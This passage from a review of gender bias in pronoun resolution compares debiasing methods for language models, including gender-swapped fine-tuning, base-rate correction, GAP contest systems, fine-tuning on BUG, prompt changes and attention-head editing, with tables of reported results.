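De Vassimon Manela and colleagues applied gender swapping to pronoun prediction. They fine-tuned one version of BERT on ordinary text and another on the same text plus a gender-swapped copy, then calculated the skew and stereotype scores described earlier. The last two columns show estimates of how often each version predicted "he", calculated in the same way as for the unmodified models.

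| Version of BERT | Skew | Stereotype | "He" for male-dominated jobs | "He" for female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.8 | 17.3 | 95% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned without swapping | 57.2 | 7.9 | 99% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned with swapping | 49.8 | 0.1 | 91% | 91% |

Swapping almost eliminated the difference in pronoun choice between jobs, but BERT then chose "he" for about nine in ten people regardless of their job. This male skew was larger than before any fine-tuning.

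The January 2021 version of the paper prints the two scores for each fine-tuned model the wrong way round, in both the table and the text. Recalculating them from the paper's F1 values gives the figures above. As printed, a skew of 0.1 and a stereotype score of 49.8 would imply the opposite result, that swapping had removed the preference for "he" and left strong job stereotypes.

In the abstract of the published version, de Vassimon Manela and colleagues state that swapping reduced both skew and stereotype compared with fine-tuning without it. This holds whichever order the scores are in. But most of the reduction in skew undid part of the harm that fine-tuning had caused.

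Fine-tuning on text with equal numbers of "he" and "she" left a surprisingly strong preference for "he". One possible reason is that in most sentences in ordinary documents, earlier words make the pronoun clear. A model can learn to follow those clues without changing what it does when they are missing, as they are in the WinoBias sentences. If so, balanced fine-tuning text can remove associations between pronouns and particular jobs but still leave the default preference for "he" from pretraining.

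### Dividing by the base rate

If male skew comes from the base rate of "he", there is an obvious correction that needs no training. Dividing a model's odds of "he" by the base-rate odds should leave only the evidence from the context:

corrected odds = [P(he | context) / P(she | context)] ÷ [P(he) / P(she)]

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues tried this correction on BERT and RoBERTa. BERT's skew toward "he" fell only from 43.8 to 41.6, which lowered the estimated share of cases where it chose "he" from 88% to 86%. The correction moved RoBERTa from a mild skew of 9.2 toward "she" to a skew of 46.6 toward "he", raising its estimated share from 41% to about 89%.

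Correcting for a language model's base rate of "he" and "she" fails because the model has no single base rate. Its preference between the pronouns depends on the words around the blank, even when those words have nothing to do with gender. Suppose a model gives "he" 30% and "she" 70% in the neutral context that researchers use to measure the base rate, but 50% each in sentences about workers. The correction divides the even odds by 30/70, which gives odds of 7 to 3 in favor of "he", although the model had no preference in those sentences.

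Dividing by the base rate raised RoBERTa's odds of "he", so the base rate measured on neutral sentences must have favored "she". Some of the models that Belem and colleagues tested had the same kind of mismatch between neutral sentences and sentences about workers.

A better estimate of the base rate could reduce male skew, but it would not help a system interpret "she", because the base rate cancels out in interpretation.

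### Systems built for GAP

In 2019 Google and the competition website Kaggle ran a contest to resolve the pronouns in GAP, which let entrants train on balanced real text. *Resolving Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns with BERT* (Ionita, Kashnitsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that combined parts of two entries, which finished 5th and 22nd. The system averaged the predictions of several BERT classifiers and smaller networks. It also used the answers of older coreference systems and the distances between the names.

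One system had an F1 of 92.3 for "he" and 89.8 for "she" on the GAP test set, a "she"-to-"he" ratio of 0.97. The four systems that Webster and colleagues tested in 2018 had ratios of 0.82 to 0.92 on GAP's development set.

Those older systems had a harder task, though, because the contest gave its entrants the two candidate names. Even simple grammatical rules had reached a ratio of 1.00 when choosing only between the marked names. Ionita and colleagues also didn't train the same system on unbalanced passages, so the improvement could come from the balanced training text, the easier task or a more capable model.

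Participants in the contest also found 158 mislabeled passages in GAP, 66 of them in the test set. Of those 66, 39 had feminine pronouns and 27 had masculine ones. With the corrected labels, the system's F1 was 92.8 for "he" and 92.1 for "she", and the ratio rose to 0.99. The test set has 1,000 passages for each gender, and the corrections changed a net 25 of the system's answers for feminine pronouns from wrong to right, compared with 6 for masculine pronouns.

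Earlier studies used the original labels, so part of the gap they found on GAP was probably the test's fault. (The corrections may flatter the new systems slightly, if participants looked for errors mainly where their own systems disagreed with the label.)

After the corrections, the system was still slightly less confident in the right answer for "she" than for "he". The contest scored entries by log loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the system gives to the right answer, so lower scores are better. The log loss was 0.241 for "he" and 0.273 for "she", which correspond to typical probabilities of 79% and 76%. Ionita and colleagues point out that the contest averaged this score over all passages, so entrants had no incentive to treat the two genders equally. The remaining difference is small enough that the extra names in GAP's feminine passages could explain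 it.

### Fine-tuning on BUG

Levy and colleagues deliberately overexposed a system to exceptions instead of balancing its training data. They fine-tuned SpanBERT on about 29,900 real sentences from BUG in which the pronoun contradicted the job's gender stereotype, such as those about a female police officer or a male nurse. They then tested it on the human-checked sentences.

| SpanBERT | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap, in points | Stereotype gap, in points |
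|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 65.1% | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 64.1% | 5.8 | 2.9 |

Both gaps fell by roughly half. This is one of the few fixes with before-and-after figures for the accuracy gap. Accuracy must have fallen from about 67.4% to 65.4% on "he" and risen from about 57.2% to 59.6% on "she", given the overall scores and the test's mix of masculine and feminine sentences. A little more than half of the narrowing came from better results on "she", and the rest from worse results on "he".

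The training text for this fix was not balanced by pronoun, so the result provides little evidence about whether balancing it would help. The result does fit the explanation that women appear too rarely in certain roles, because the new examples showed women in those roles.

The system may also have seen part of the test during training. Levy and colleagues describe the checked sentences used for the test as held out, but they drew them from BUG, the same collection as the training data. The 29,900 stereotype-breaking sentences used for training equal, to the nearest hundred, the total number in BUG, so they may include the 420 checked sentences of that kind.

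### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest intervention to make with large language models. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on the Type 2 sentences of WinoBias, in which the grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to. It reports accuracy by pronoun as well as by stereotype.

In the first method, the researchers gave the model no instructions and took the job title to which it assigned the higher probability as its answer. In the second, they asked a multiple-choice question. In the third, they put three solved examples before the question. For one model, they also asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table omits two sets of scores that appear to contain printing errors.

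| Model and method | "He" | "She" | Accuracy gap, in points | Stereotype gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no instructions | 88.2% | 73.0% | 15.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, question | 96.3% | 93.6% | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, question with examples | 97.9% | 95.9% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, question with reasoning | 91.3% | 89.5% | 1.9 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B, no instructions | 91.4% | 78.1% | 13.3 | 22.4 |
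| Mistral 7B, question with examples | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| Falcon 40B, no instructions | 90.6% | 84.2% | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| Falcon 40B, question | 95.7% | 89.9% | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| Falcon 40B, question with examples | 85.1% | 79.8% | 5.3 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, question | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, question with examples | 98.7% | 97.4% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Accuracy is higher for "he" in every row, and Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that unbalanced training text may be the reason, though they did not test this. Their results show that the gap also depends on the method used. Llama 3 8B's accuracy gap was 15 points without instructions and less than 3 with a plain question, even though the model had learned from the same text in both cases. The gap narrowed because accuracy rose by 21 points for "she" and by only 8 for "he".

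Part of that narrowing is a ceiling effect, because a model that gets almost everything right has little room for a gap. Llama 3 8B made 2.3 times as many errors on "she" as on "he" without instructions, 1.7 times as many with the question, and 1.9 times as many with examples. Prompting removed most of the errors on both pronouns but changed the ratio between them less. The smallest gaps are also uncertain. Llama 3 8B's gap of 2.6 points, measured on about 790 sentences for each pronoun, is only a little more than twice its standard error.

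Solved examples helped Llama 3 8B but lowered Falcon's accuracy on both pronouns by about 10 points. Reasoning lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on both pronouns and more than doubled its stereotype gap compared with the plain question. (In their discussion, the researchers describe reasoning as the fairer method, but their own figures show the reverse.)

The study also compares two of the models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Without any instructions in the prompt, the results were:

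| Model | Accuracy gap before tuning | Accuracy gap after | Stereotype gap before | Stereotype gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.7 | 13.3 | 29.6 | 22.4 |
| Falcon 40B | 7.8 | 6.4 | 23.9 | 19.2 |

Mistral improved on both pronouns, but more on "he". Its stereotype gap shrank by 7 points, while its accuracy gap grew by almost 4. A fix tested only on stereotypes could also widen the accuracy gap without anyone noticing.

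### Prompts that try to remove bias

Sivakumar and colleagues went on to test prompts designed to reduce bias, but they report these results only by stereotype. For Llama 3 8B they were:

| Prompt | Fits stereotype | Breaks stereotype | Stereotype gap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 98.4% | 91.5% | 6.9 | 94.9% |
| Request for an unbiased answer | 98.5% | 89.8% | 8.7 | 94.2% |
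| Request to reconsider the first answer | 98.3% | 88.8% | 9.4 | 93.6% |
| Jobs first replaced by neutral placeholders | 91.4% | 89.3% | 2.1 | 90.3% |
| Statement that all workers reverse the stereotype | 80.5% | 95.4% | −14.9 | 87.9% |
| Statement that most workers reverse the stereotype | 95.4% | 96.6% | −1.2 | 96.0% |

Asking the model to be fair, or to think again, made the gap slightly larger. In the placeholder method, the model first answers the question with neutral terms in place of the jobs, then answers it again with the real jobs. This narrowed the gap, but only by making the model less accurate on sentences that fit the stereotype. Accuracy on sentences that break the stereotype didn't improve.

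The last two prompts begin with false statements, such as the claim that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. The version with "most" gave Llama 3 8B its best average accuracy and almost no gap. Harmless statements such as "all people are alive" barely changed accuracy, so the improvement depended on the content of the false statements.

However, the same prompt overcorrected in some other models. Llama 3 70B had a stereotype gap of only 2.0 points with the plain question, but with the "most" statement it did 9.0 points better on sentences that broke the stereotype. Mistral did 13.8 points better on those sentences with the same statement. In Falcon, by contrast, the gap fell from 11.0 to 2.3 points with almost no loss of accuracy. A prompt that adds an opposite bias works only when the two biases are about the same size, and users would have to measure the original bias to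 know whether they are.

Sivakumar and colleagues also measured how much more often a model chose each job when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". For Llama 3 8B, the average size of this difference across all jobs, whichever pronoun it favored, was 7.3 points in Type 2 sentences and 48.7 in Type 1 sentences. Placeholders lowered the Type 1 figure to 8.5. But the multiple-choice question also offered "Unknown", and a model that always chose it would show no difference, so a low figure doesn't show that the model resolves more pronouns correctly.

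Longer sets of solved examples reduced the gap moderately. With 100 examples that broke stereotypes, the average gap across both sentence types fell from 27.8 points to 20.6, and accuracy on Type 2 sentences fell from 94.9% to 90.5%.

### Editing parts of a model

Another approach is to find the components responsible for a bias and change only those. In the same 2025 study, Sivakumar and colleagues looked for attention heads in Mistral 7B that linked jobs to pronouns in a biased way. They replaced the output of each of the few most biased heads, out of 1,024, with its average value, so that the head contributed the same thing to every sentence.

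| Heads replaced | Fits stereotype | Breaks stereotype | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 73.6% | 22.4 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 79.3% | 18.2 |
| 5 | 97.7% | 84.9% | 12.9 |
| 10 | 96.5% | 84.1% | 12.4 |
| 20 | 96.1% | 78.9% | 17.2 |

Unlike most repairs, this one improved accuracy on sentences that broke the stereotype without reducing it on the others. The researchers do not give scores by pronoun, but average accuracy with five heads replaced was 91.3%. Even if the model got every "he" sentence right, it must have got at least 82.6% of the "she" sentences right, compared with 78.1% before the repair. The repair therefore improved accuracy on "she" sentences, but the gap between the pronouns could have narrowed or widened.

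The researchers used WinoBias both to choose the heads and to test the edited model, so the gain on other sentences might be smaller. They also report no test of the edited model's general language ability.

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, measured that drawback in GPT-2 small. They looked for attention heads that affect the next pronoun after openings such as "The nurse said that". To test a head, they replaced its output with the output it gave for "The man said that" and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then fine-tuned only ten of the model's 144 heads on the balanced subset of BUG, and compared this with fine-tuning larger parts of the model or ten random heads.

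The WinoBias prediction test measured how often the model gave the stereotyped version of a sentence a higher probability than the other version. It does not give an accuracy figure for "she". The table shows improvements relative to the original model and includes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Part fine-tuned | Improvement on WinoBias | Increase in perplexity |
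|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 4.6% | 44.2% |
| Last four attention layers | 4.2% | 12.6% |
| Ten heads chosen by their effect on pronouns | 0.9% to 1.4% | 16.6% to 17.5% |
| Ten random heads | 1.9% | 17.0% |

The chosen heads did no better on WinoBias than random ones, and neither improvement was statistically significant. On CrowS-Pairs, the chosen heads gave the best results, with improvements of 3.5% to 4.8%, while the random heads gave no improvement. Chintam and colleagues conclude that the heads a method finds depend on the sentences used to find them. The heads that influence which pronoun follows "The nurse said that" may not be the same heads that help a model connect a pronoun with one of two people.

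### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Fine-tuning can also use very little text. In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) picked the sentences on which BERT's predictions for masculine and feminine words differed most, and replaced the gendered words with phrases such as "he or she". They then fine-tuned BERT on 10 or 100 of the altered sentences.

StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped word to one that breaks the stereotype, with 50% as the ideal. BERT's score fell from 60.3% to 59.4% after 10 examples and 58.0% after 100. Its general ability, measured by how often it preferred a meaningful word to a meaningless one, fell further, from 84.2% to 80.3% and then 78.7%. Replacing "he" and "she" with "they" preserved more of this ability but left the stereotype score almost unchanged.

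Thakur and colleagues did not test coreference. Neither did Bartl and colleagues (2020), who fine-tuned BERT on a gender-swapped version of GAP but measured only the associations between gendered words and job titles. GAP would have been a natural test of whether the swapping improved accuracy on "she", since its passages are already labeled with the correct answers for both pronouns.
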